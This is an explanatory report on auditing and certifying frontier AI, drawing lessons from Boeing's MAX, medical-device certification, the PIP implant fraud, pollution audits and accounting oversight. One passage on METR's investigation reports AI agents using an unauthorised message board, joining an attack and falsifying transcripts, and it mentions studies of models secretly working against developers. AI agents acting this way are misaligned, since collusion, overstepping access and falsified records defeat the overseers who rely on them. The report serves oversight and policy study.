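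In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government by misleading the FAA about MCAS. The department agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid a settlement and improved its compliance. On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. That May, prosecutors decided that Boeing had breached the agreement, according to *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), an account in The Volokh Conspiracy by the lawyer for the victims' families.

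Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal. In 2025 the department asked to withdraw the charge instead, arguing that a jury might acquit the company (WTOP News, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026). Boeing agreed to pay a $243.6 million fine, put $444.5 million into a fund for the victims' families and spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality (Reuters, *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

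O'Connor dismissed the case that November, although he thought the deal failed to secure "the necessary accountability". *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2026 and refused in May to rehear the families' appeals. Boeing therefore has no conviction, although it paid heavily.

Prosecutors charged only one person, Mark Forkner, the 737's former chief technical pilot. They alleged that he discovered the MCAS redesign in 2016 and hid it from the FAA officials who set pilot training. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022. As with Scrushy at HealthSouth, prosecutors struggled to prove what one person in a large company had known and intended.

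### The reform law and Boeing's authority today

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Several of its provisions answer specific failures on the MAX:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can take over safety-critical functions without a pilot's command, including how those systems can fail.
- The FAA must check assumptions about pilots' behaviour before it delegates findings on critical design features.
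- The FAA must approve each member of a manufacturer's ODA unit.
- Manufacturers face larger fines for putting undue pressure on those members.

The fines have been small for a company of Boeing's size. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases involving alleged pressure on ODA members, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. In September 2025 the FAA proposed a $3.1 million fine for a series of violations. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed an ODA member to approve a 737 MAX that the member considered non-compliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule.

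Boeing kept its ODA throughout, but the FAA took back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates, for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and FAA staff issued them in alternating weeks. After eight months, the two groups' findings on production quality were comparable, so the FAA returned the job to Boeing for both models on 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

This was a sensible test, and much better than the FAA's attempt to restore the authority in 2023. According to View from the Wing, the inspector general found that officials had used no objective criteria in that attempt and had relied on just three inspections for the 787. But the alternating weeks tested routine checks of finished aircraft, by staff who knew the FAA would compare results. They provide little evidence about how delegated staff would handle another case like MCAS, where the difficult judgement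 is about the design.

### Whether delegation would suit M

Suppose a state agency authorised five of the developer's safety staff to approve new versions of M on its behalf. They would already have the test logs and the expertise that outside auditors have to negotiate for. The agency could adapt the alternating-weeks arrangement by having its own testers check every second update. It should also follow the reform law by approving the five people itself and requiring the developer to disclose new capabilities and how they might fail. The MAX case is a reason to also require delegated staff to report serious doubts directly to the agency, even if colleagues have dismissed them.

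The technical foundations would be much harder to copy. Aviation has agreed classes of failure, and engineers can work backwards from the loss of an aircraft to the sensor that might cause it. A failure of M's filter might lead to nothing or to a biological attack, depending on who was using M. Aviation also has decades of accident data. Flight recorders helped investigators connect MCAS to two crashes within months, whereas misuse of M may go unnoticed. The FAA lost track of one important system even though it had experienced engineers. A new AI office with few technical staff would be less able to decide what it could safely delegate, so delegation would be a poor substitute for hiring more technical staff.

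The outside evaluators who now work inside some AI companies have access similar to that of Boeing's representatives, but another organisation employs them and no government has authorised them to approve a model. The OpenAI executives who can veto training runs are a closer match, because the company they may have to stop also pays and promotes them. Unlike at Boeing, no regulator approves their appointment or can fine the company for pressuring them.

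## Medical devices: private certifiers and products that change after approval

In the United States, a government agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), makes the final decision to clear or approve most medical devices that pose more than a low risk. In the European Union, a private notified body, which the manufacturer chooses and pays, issues a certificate, and the manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity. (Notified bodies will also assess some biometric systems under the AI Act.) Both arrangements began when devices stayed the same after approval, but they now cover AI software that its makers want to retrain every few months.

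### What each route demands

| Route | Which devices | What the maker must show | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 510(k) clearance | Mostly moderate risk, with a similar device already on the market | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one, usually from laboratory tests and sometimes from clinical data | FDA |
| US De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with nothing similar on the market | Stated controls, such as particular tests or warnings, give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective | FDA |
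| US premarket approval | Highest risk | The device is safe and effective in its own right, usually from clinical trials; the FDA normally inspects the factory too | FDA |
| EU self-declaration | Lowest risk | A technical file and a clinical evaluation, which the maker keeps | The maker |
| EU certificate | All higher classes | A quality system that passes an audit and a technical file with clinical evidence; for implants and the riskiest devices, usually clinical trials | A notified body, then the maker |

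The FDA regulates only some AI health tools as devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Suppose a company makes software that flags suspected bleeding on brain scans so that a radiologist reads those scans first. In the United States, the company would probably apply for 510(k) clearance and compare its software with a rival product the FDA cleared a few years ago. In the EU, software that informs a diagnosis generally falls above the lowest class, so the company would need a notified body.

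The FDA grants 510(k) clearance by comparing a new device with an older one. If the older device was mediocre, or was itself cleared by comparison with a still older one, the new device can inherit its faults. The process has gone wrong with devices simpler than AI. In August 2010, DePuy recalled about 93,000 hip implants worldwide. The FDA had cleared the American version through 510(k) without a clinical trial.

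The company must also state in a 510(k) that, to the best of its knowledge, everything it submitted is truthful and accurate and that it has left out no material fact. This statement covers the evidence, and the FDA judges the device. In the EU, the company declares that the device itself complies, even when a notified body has already certified it.

### Approving changes in advance

A maker normally needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which may include retraining a model on new data. Congress created an exception in 2022, the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes future changes in its original application, and the FDA approves the plan together with the device. The current rules for AI are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for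 Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the plan is available on all three American routes and that the maker does not need a new application for each change it covers.

A plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, summarises:

- the planned modifications, described specifically enough to test
- the method for developing, validating and releasing them, including the data, the pass marks and how users will learn of the update
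- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes

The company might plan to retrain the brain-scan software's model on scans from more brands of scanner. It sets aside 1,000 scans that it will never use for training, 400 with bleeding and 600 without. A new version must flag at least 370 of the 400 scans with bleeding, raise false alarms on no more than 60 of the other 600, and do no worse than the current version on any brand of scanner.

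The company retrains the model on 20,000 extra scans from a brand listed in the plan. The new version finds 380 bleeds and raises 48 false alarms, with no decline on any brand. The company records the results, updates the instructions for users and releases the new version without asking the FDA.

Next, the company trains the software to detect blocked arteries as well. The FDA never judged whether the software was safe for that purpose, so the company needs a new submission, however well the new version performs. It would also need a new submission before telling hospitals that nobody has to read the scans the software marks as clear, even if the software's weights had not changed.

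A planned update can also break the plan. If a retrained version finds only 365 bleeds, it has failed and the company can't release it under the plan. The company can't lower the pass mark to 360, because changing the plan generally requires a new submission too. Using a kind of training data the plan didn't describe would also break the plan.

Under the plan, the company decides whether each update passes and declares internally that it meets criteria a regulator fixed beforehand. FDA inspectors may look at the records later, but no outsider approves version 1.1 before it processes patients' scans. Fixed criteria are much better than criteria the company can rewrite, but if its engineers test a dozen versions on the same 1,000 scans, they will learn a good deal about those scans.

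M's developer could write a similar plan for its filter. A plan for M as a whole would be harder to write, because a plan depends on a stated purpose and M has thousands of uses. The FDA has barely begun to address this problem. As of September 2026, the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI or a large language model, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA has published a discussion paper on such devices, with comments due in October.

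### How often AI devices are recalled

The Medical Futurist counted 1,614 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's public list in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. The agency cautions that the list is incomplete (Laurent 2026, *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways*). Growth has been concentrated in specialties that rely on images, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

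In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 of these devices, nearly all cleared by 510(k), against the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found recalls for 60, or 6.3%. An American recall often means a correction, such as a software fix, rather than a withdrawal from sale.

Those 60 devices had 182 recall events, because a device can be recalled more than once. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the events, and lost or delayed functions caused 44. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices. This timing suggests that many faults were already present when the FDA cleared the devices. Even so, 96.6% of devices had no recall in their first year.

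After adjusting for the maker's type, the year and the medical specialty, Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds (2.4 to 14.6). Public companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls.

Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch too early. A more mundane explanation is that public companies sell more units to more hospitals, so more people can notice a fault. These companies may also be better at reporting faults. A lack of recalls may therefore mean either that a device is safe or that nobody is checking it.

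The result on validation is easier to believe, and a second study supports it. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren and Caiani, 2026) looked at 903 devices and also linked missing information about clinical studies to more recalls. The two studies draw on much the same devices, so they aren't independent. Both also rely on public documents, and a maker may have tested a device without the FDA's summary mentioning it. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the agency was "not able to confirm" the numbers in Lee and colleagues' study.

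Lee and colleagues propose that the FDA require tests on new patients before clearance, or issue clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data. An expiring clearance would suit software well because the most important evidence comes from hospitals where the maker never tested the product, and that evidence doesn't exist yet when the FDA decides.

### What TÜV Rheinland certified at PIP

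The worst failure of Europe's private certifiers involved a product that was not supposed to change. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants, and its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a successor of the German boiler inspectors. PIP sold nearly a million implants with defective gel between 2001 and 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. About 30,000 French women were affected, and more than 18,000 of them had their implants removed.

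TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. After the EU moved breast implants into the highest risk class, PIP submitted its implant's design on 25 February 2004, and TÜV issued a separate design certificate 19 days later. The design file named a medical-grade gel made by the American company Nusil. These dates are in the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), one of several judgments on the case by France's highest civil court.

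By then PIP had been filling implants with an unapproved industrial gel for more than a year, since October 2002. TÜV inspected PIP's premises 13 times between 1997 and January 2010. It announced its visits, so employees had time to hide the containers. According to the commercial court in Toulon, TÜV never took an implant from the production line to analyse its contents. The auditors who visited the factory did not have the design file, which the Paris appeal court thought might explain why they didn't know which gel to look for.

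TÜV's auditors could still have caught the fraud from the paperwork. PIP deleted its purchases of industrial gel from its records but left its purchases of Nusil gel. The Nusil purchases fell sharply from 2002 and stopped in 2004, when PIP made about 20,000 implants, as many as in the previous three years combined. The auditors examined the purchasing department that November and did not notice the discrepancy.

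French health inspectors found the substitution on 16 and 17 March 2010. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later, and its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, was later sentenced to four years in prison. Because PIP was bankrupt, the women sought compensation from the certifier.

### Schmitt and the French judgments

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had read PIP's invoices and delivery notes. The German courts asked the EU's highest court what the medical device directive then in force required of a notified body.

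The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But once it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take "all the steps necessary" to meet its obligations. The court also held that a notified body's work is meant to protect patients, but left national law to determine when patients can claim damages. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017.

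The French courts took much longer to settle on an answer.

| Date | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Toulon commercial court | TÜV is liable and must pay each claimant €3,000 |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | TÜV committed no fault |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | The 2015 ruling is void |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court, in another case | TÜV is liable for implants sold from April 2001 |
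| May 2021 | Paris appeal court, rehearing the 2013 case | TÜV is liable from September 2006 |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | TÜV was at fault, but the Lyon appeal court must reconsider the dates and damages |
| January 2026 | Toulon commercial court | TÜV must pay 371 women final compensation |

The 2015 ruling was overturned because the appeal judges had not asked whether PIP's accounts would have shown that it bought too little gel, according to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale. After that, most of the argument was about what counts as evidence under the Schmitt ruling. TÜV said it had no warning that would have triggered further checks. It argued that PIP bought many raw materials, including seven other Nusil gels, and might have had leftover stock, so matching purchases to output was complex, and nobody would attempt it without already suspecting fraud. It added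 that PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other makers' until late 2009.

The judges were right to reject the argument about purchases. Leftover stock could explain a small shortfall, but it could hardly explain a year of record production without a single order. A phone call to Nusil would have resolved the question. The Cour de cassation accepted that the mismatch between production and purchases was an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit, and that such a visit would have exposed the gel.

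The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), another of the four judgments given that day, also upheld findings that the auditors had recorded serious and recurring problems with sterilisation and complaint handling, played them down, and recommended that PIP keep its certificate. TÜV's French subsidiary, which employed the auditors, had grown steadily closer to PIP and had helped set the certifier's fee. The court also allowed claims from women outside the EU, because buyers there had trusted the CE mark too.

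In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland says that its job was to verify PIP's procedures, "not to test the final products", and that the criminal courts treated it as one of PIP's victims. Both points are true, but neither excuses auditors who looked at purchasing records without comparing them with production. An auditor of M could compare the developer's report with its computing logs in the same way. If the developer reports 3,000 test attempts, the logs should show 3,000 runs.

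The final awards came in January 2026, almost 16 years after the inspectors' visit. They ranged from €6,000 to €47,000, and the women's lawyer expects more rulings over the next two years, according to EFE.

### Stricter duties, and what they cost

Under the old directive, a notified body could make unannounced visits but rarely had to. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which legislators passed in 2017, turned several of the lessons from PIP into duties:

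- A notified body must audit each manufacturer at least once a year and visit unannounced at least once every five years.
- During an unannounced visit it must test samples from the production line, or devices already on the market.
- For devices in the highest risk class it must check, where appropriate, that the materials bought match the number of devices made.
- A lead auditor should generally not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

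The check on materials would have exposed PIP in 2004. The five-year rule is weaker. It would have guaranteed a surprise visit during PIP's fraud, but possibly not until October 2007, five years after the fraud began. In 2013 the European Commission had recommended an unannounced visit at least every three years.

Notified bodies also had to apply for designation again under tougher criteria, and many did not apply or could not qualify. Only about 20 had qualified when the Regulation took effect in May 2021, a year later than planned. They had to assess new devices and reassess those that had been on sale for years. The Commission counted 8,120 applications from manufacturers and 1,990 certificates issued by October 2022. Certification commonly took more than a year, and some manufacturers planned to drop older products rather than pay to have them certified.

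More than 17,000 certificates issued under the old directives were due to expire in the first five months of 2024, and there were too few certifiers to apply the stricter new rules. In 2023, to avoid shortages in hospitals, the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others, provided the manufacturer had applied for a new certificate. Patients can therefore still receive devices certified under the same system under which PIP was certified. In December 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing the five-year limit on new certificates.

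## Whether a paid auditor can be independent, and who audits the auditor

PIP chose and paid its certifier, and from 2028 large developers in Illinois will choose and pay their auditors. The usual worry is that competition for clients favors lenient auditors, even if nobody takes a bribe. A client that expects a bad report can hire someone else, so strict auditors lose clients until lenient ones do most of the work.

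The argument fails if clients have a reason to want strict auditors. Some do, because investors and insurers may ignore a report from an auditor with a poor reputation. The best evidence on which pressure is stronger comes from a field experiment on factory pollution in India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the state of Gujarat have had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor measures the plant's pollution in three seasons and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The rules barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

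In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that the system hardly worked. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, which for most of them was less than the cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors were presumably inventing readings. The regulator considered the reports useless and barely reviewed them.

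The researchers and the regulator then ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, stayed under the old system. The rest got four changes at once:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- A technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random sample of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Each reading had a 20% chance of such a "back-check".
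- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the agency's.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, and a suspicious number of readings fell just below it. The reforms cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants that had not chosen them, so the improvement came from the new arrangement rather than from better auditors.

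Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, so both honest reporting and the threat of punishment were probably necessary.

Because the four changes were made together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own. The old system already had rotation and the threat of decertification, so those two safeguards are not enough by themselves.

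Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other industries. A back-check of M would be easier in one way than those in Gujarat, because a second tester could run the same 100 attempts on a stored copy of M 1.0, whereas a factory's emissions change from week to week. But an auditor also has to judge whether a developer's internal controls are adequate, and nobody can check that judgement by repeating a measurement.

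### Credit ratings, Enron and FTX

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to grade them. If an agency's staff thought a bundle did not deserve the top grade, AAA, the bank could go to a more lenient competitor, as the policy analyst Keller Scholl recounts in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. The official US inquiry into the crisis reported that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 later lost that grade.

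Bad forecasts of house prices explain part of that record, since many people who did not sell ratings also misjudged the market. Two studies cited by Duflo and colleagues better isolate the conflict of interest. In one, an agency's internal surveillance team rated complex securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team. The other compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

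In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work for the company. Most of Andersen's clients left after Enron's fraud came to light, which is the best example of a bad auditor losing business because of its damaged reputation. Scholl doubts this would happen again, because so few large accounting firms remain that governments have avoided destroying another.

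Prager Metis, which audited the cryptocurrency exchange FTX before it collapsed in 2022, settled with the SEC over those audits for $745,000. The SEC alleged that the firm had not properly assessed whether it had the competence and resources for the job. An auditor of AI systems could make the same mistake even if a charity, rather than the company being audited, paid its fees.

### The debate over licensed verifiers

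In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose that governments set the outcomes they want and require AI companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. Those regulators would compete to find better methods. They argue that legislatures lack the expertise to write detailed technical rules, and that self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public.

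Fathom's proposal for independent verification organisations (IVOs) is similar but voluntary. A developer that opted in would gain partial protection from liability. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, says this would separate factual questions about a model's safety from political choices about how much risk to accept. He told CNBC (2026) that without government oversight, verifiers could come to depend on the large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff", which he proposes to address by making their licences revocable.

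Scholl replied in July 2026 that the rating agencies had government certification too. Their penalties came about a decade late and never threatened their survival, whereas a strict agency would have lost business immediately. Standard & Poor's paid $1.375 billion in 2015 and Moody's about $864 million in 2017, and both still dominate the market. Scholl expects IVOs to do the minimum the government accepts and to compete on speed and cost. Buyers may not object, because a company that buys access to M would bear little of the harm from a biological attack, whereas a building's owner wants strict fire inspections because the owner would suffer in a fire.

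The disagreement is largely about how likely a lenient verifier is to lose its licence. Suppose keeping M's developer as a client is worth $10 million to a verifier whose business is worth $100 million. The threat of losing its licence outweighs the value of the client only if a lenient report has more than a 10% chance of getting the licence revoked. A fault in M's safeguards might stay hidden for years, so a government that waited for a disaster would rarely revoke a licence in time. The government would have to check the verifiers' work itself.

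Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for a lenient verifier, but Scholl objects that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better methods. The Gujarat experiment suggests that a government could give more assignments to verifiers whose findings hold up when someone repeats the tests, so they would still compete, but on accuracy. This wouldn't work as well for estimates of rare catastrophes, which are hard to check.

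### What the new laws forbid

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor but may not make any payment depend on the audit's results.

These rules would stop M's developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but it could still replace a strict auditor the next year. The threat of replacement is the incentive that matters most in the argument about competition. The audit clause does not expressly bar a firm from helping write a developer's framework and later auditing compliance with it, though the general auditing standards the clause invokes probably would. The EU AI Act expressly bars notified bodies from consultancy work that could compromise their independence.

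California's AB 1405 has a broader test. According to CalMatters' summary of the law, an auditor may not take on an audit if any financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with the client during the audit. Earlier versions also barred an auditor from joining a client within 12 months of finishing an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months. Legislators removed both cooling-off periods, so an auditor can now accept a job with M's developer soon after signing a favourable report.

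AB 1405 protects an audit firm's employees if they report wrongdoing, but the Illinois law lacks this protection. With it, a junior auditor whose firm had ignored failed tests could more safely tell the state.

| | Gujarat experiment | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The researchers, at random | The developer | The client |
| Who pays? | A central fund, at a flat rate | The developer | The client |
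| Who repeats the auditor's work? | A technical agency, unannounced | Nobody | Nobody, though the state can investigate complaints |
| Does accuracy raise the auditor's pay? | Yes, in the second year | No | No |

Under the FRONTIER Act, too, each developer would choose its own IVO.

Koivula and Tlaie propose something closer to the Gujarat system. AI companies would pay into a common fund, perhaps 0.05% of what they invest in developing general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million each for the largest. The fund, run by an independent nonprofit, would choose and pay the assessors and rotate them between companies. Industry representatives would help govern the fund, so its independence would depend on how many seats they got. The plan also lacks back-checks.

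### Who pays AI evaluators now

METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the EU's AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. In an older post, its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, said METR was then open to donations from some of those employees, provided these donations made up less than half its funding. METR still accepts free use of the companies' models.

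Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out the opposite approach. Apollo generally charges the companies it evaluates a market rate because it argues that a lasting profession needs proper pay. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome and separate grants or investments from those companies, and it excludes staff with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation.

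Donations make it easier for auditors to publish bad news, but they may not pay for a whole industry. METR said in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to CNBC, yet it has fewer than 50 full-time staff. AVERI, the institute Miles Brundage founded to promote AI audits, had raised $7.5 million at its launch, some from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Brundage sees the employees' donations as a sign that insiders want more accountability, though METR would refuse such donations.

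Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the company for access. METR took no fee for investigating the Hugging Face breach, although it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned two days, then invited the investigators back twice and supplied more data after they pointed out gaps. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. There was so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they considered unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated.

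OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and its own investigation and planned fixes were outside the scope. Wijk and colleagues admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some judgement calls about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

METR made a similar admission about its assessment of four companies' internal agents. Any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. However, the companies could not require their approval of the public report, a right that some of METR's earlier agreements had given them.

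METR's disclosure shows that removing the fee removes only part of an evaluator's conflict of interest, because a company can still punish a strict evaluator by not inviting it back. Only a legal right of access would prevent that.

### Embedded evaluators and the dismissals at OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised to do the same. Anthropic chose staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and is paying for their work directly, according to CNBC. Anthropic acknowledged that there is no settled way to fund such work and said the money should in the long term come from pooled or government sources. It was also discussing trials with METR and other nonprofits that would use their own funds.

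Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. He said the company told him orally that he was dismissed over how he had communicated with METR, but didn't tell him what he had done wrong. Balesni said he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang said the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email, which she could still access because the IT department had failed to remove permission she once needed for work. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that all three believe the reasons were pretexts, and that they warned that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

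OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the breaches went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the company cited a "significant breach of trust". In an internal memo, the company said it does not dismiss people for raising concerns and strongly agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, including continued work with outside evaluators. METR declined to comment.

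OpenAI has not published evidence that would let outsiders judge between these accounts. The dismissals may harm audits even if they were justified, because auditors often learn where to look from employees. Staff who don't know what their colleagues did wrong may decide it is safest to tell an evaluator as little as possible. A written rule on what staff may share with an auditor would protect both the staff and the company's secrets.

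### The November agreements

Four outside organisations, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, gained access to OpenAI's internal resources under agreements announced on 16 November. OpenAI says outsiders had tested early versions of its models since GPT-4.

| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
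| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal; a second assessment is not yet final |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | About six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI says the terms balance deep access against security, confidentiality and the assessors' independence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company calls this a first phase and links it to the September accord with President Trump.

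Critics say the terms fall well short of the employee-like access that Altman promised. In many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they may talk to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Zvi adds that the assessors can't read the company's internal chat, and that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

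The agreements should still produce useful evidence, particularly Apollo's reports, but none is a compliance audit of the kind Illinois will require. Goodfire looks most like a consultant. If OpenAI also controls the work, ISO/IEC would class Goodfire as a first party.

### Checking the auditors

Accreditation is one way to check an auditor. Schellman, which certified Anthropic's AI management system, is overseen by an accreditation body that reviews its procedures and watches its auditors at work. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for such certifiers, treats clients' fees as a potential threat to impartiality and bars certifiers from consulting on the management systems they certify. For AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules on what auditors must know about AI and how certifiers should calculate the time an audit needs. The rule on time could prevent the kind of price competition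 that made honest audits unaffordable in Gujarat.

Certifiers pay their accreditors, so accreditors can face the same conflict of interest. The EU limits it by having a single national accreditation body in each country, which may not make a profit or compete for business. In the United States, a certifier can choose among several accreditors. Unlike the agency in Gujarat, which repeated readings, accreditors don't routinely repeat a certifier's audits.

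American accountants face a stricter check. Until 2002 they largely reviewed each other, and Deloitte gave Andersen a clean review around the time Enron collapsed. Sarbanes-Oxley then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. Compulsory fees on those companies provide most of its funding, so auditors can't switch to a more lenient inspector. The PCAOB inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least every three years.

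Inspectors choose particular audits and examine the auditor's files. The most serious deficiency is failing to gather enough evidence to support the signed opinion.

| Audits with this deficiency | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All firms inspected | 46% | 39% |
| The four largest US firms | 26% | 20% |

These rates don't apply to all audits, because inspectors choose many cases for their higher risk. A deficient audit also doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. Still, the rates are high for a profession with detailed standards, long experience and a powerful inspector, none of which AI auditors have yet.

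Inspection seems to improve audits. The accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect with those whose governments barred its inspectors. The auditors it could inspect warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls.

No AI law yet creates a similar inspectorate. California can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from its register, but New York City's experience with hiring audits suggests that it will receive few complaints. Illinois could add inspections fairly easily. Developers there must keep the unredacted audit report while a frontier model is in use and for five years afterwards, so an inspector with the power to demand it could compare the signed conclusions with the evidence. The inspector would also need the auditor's working papers, but the audit clause does not require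 anyone to keep them.

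## What happens to the signer when the statement is false

Suppose M's developer reports that M 1.0 blocked 97 of the 100 listed attempts, an auditor certifies the report, and an employee later reveals that the true number was 60. The developer could face a fine, and the auditor could lose the right to do such audits. Whether either owes anything to the people harmed depends mostly on older law, much of it about accountants.

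### Fines for developers

California, New York and Illinois ban materially false or misleading statements in nearly the same words. California's SB 53, as quoted in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, bans all frontier developers from misstating catastrophic risk, but only large ones from misstating compliance with a framework. New York's amended RAISE Act contains both bans, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Illinois version takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year before the audits begin, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026).

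Illinois, like California, exempts statements that are both reasonable and made in good faith. The FRONTIER Act has the same exemption, but it bans only statements that the developer knows are inaccurate or misleading.

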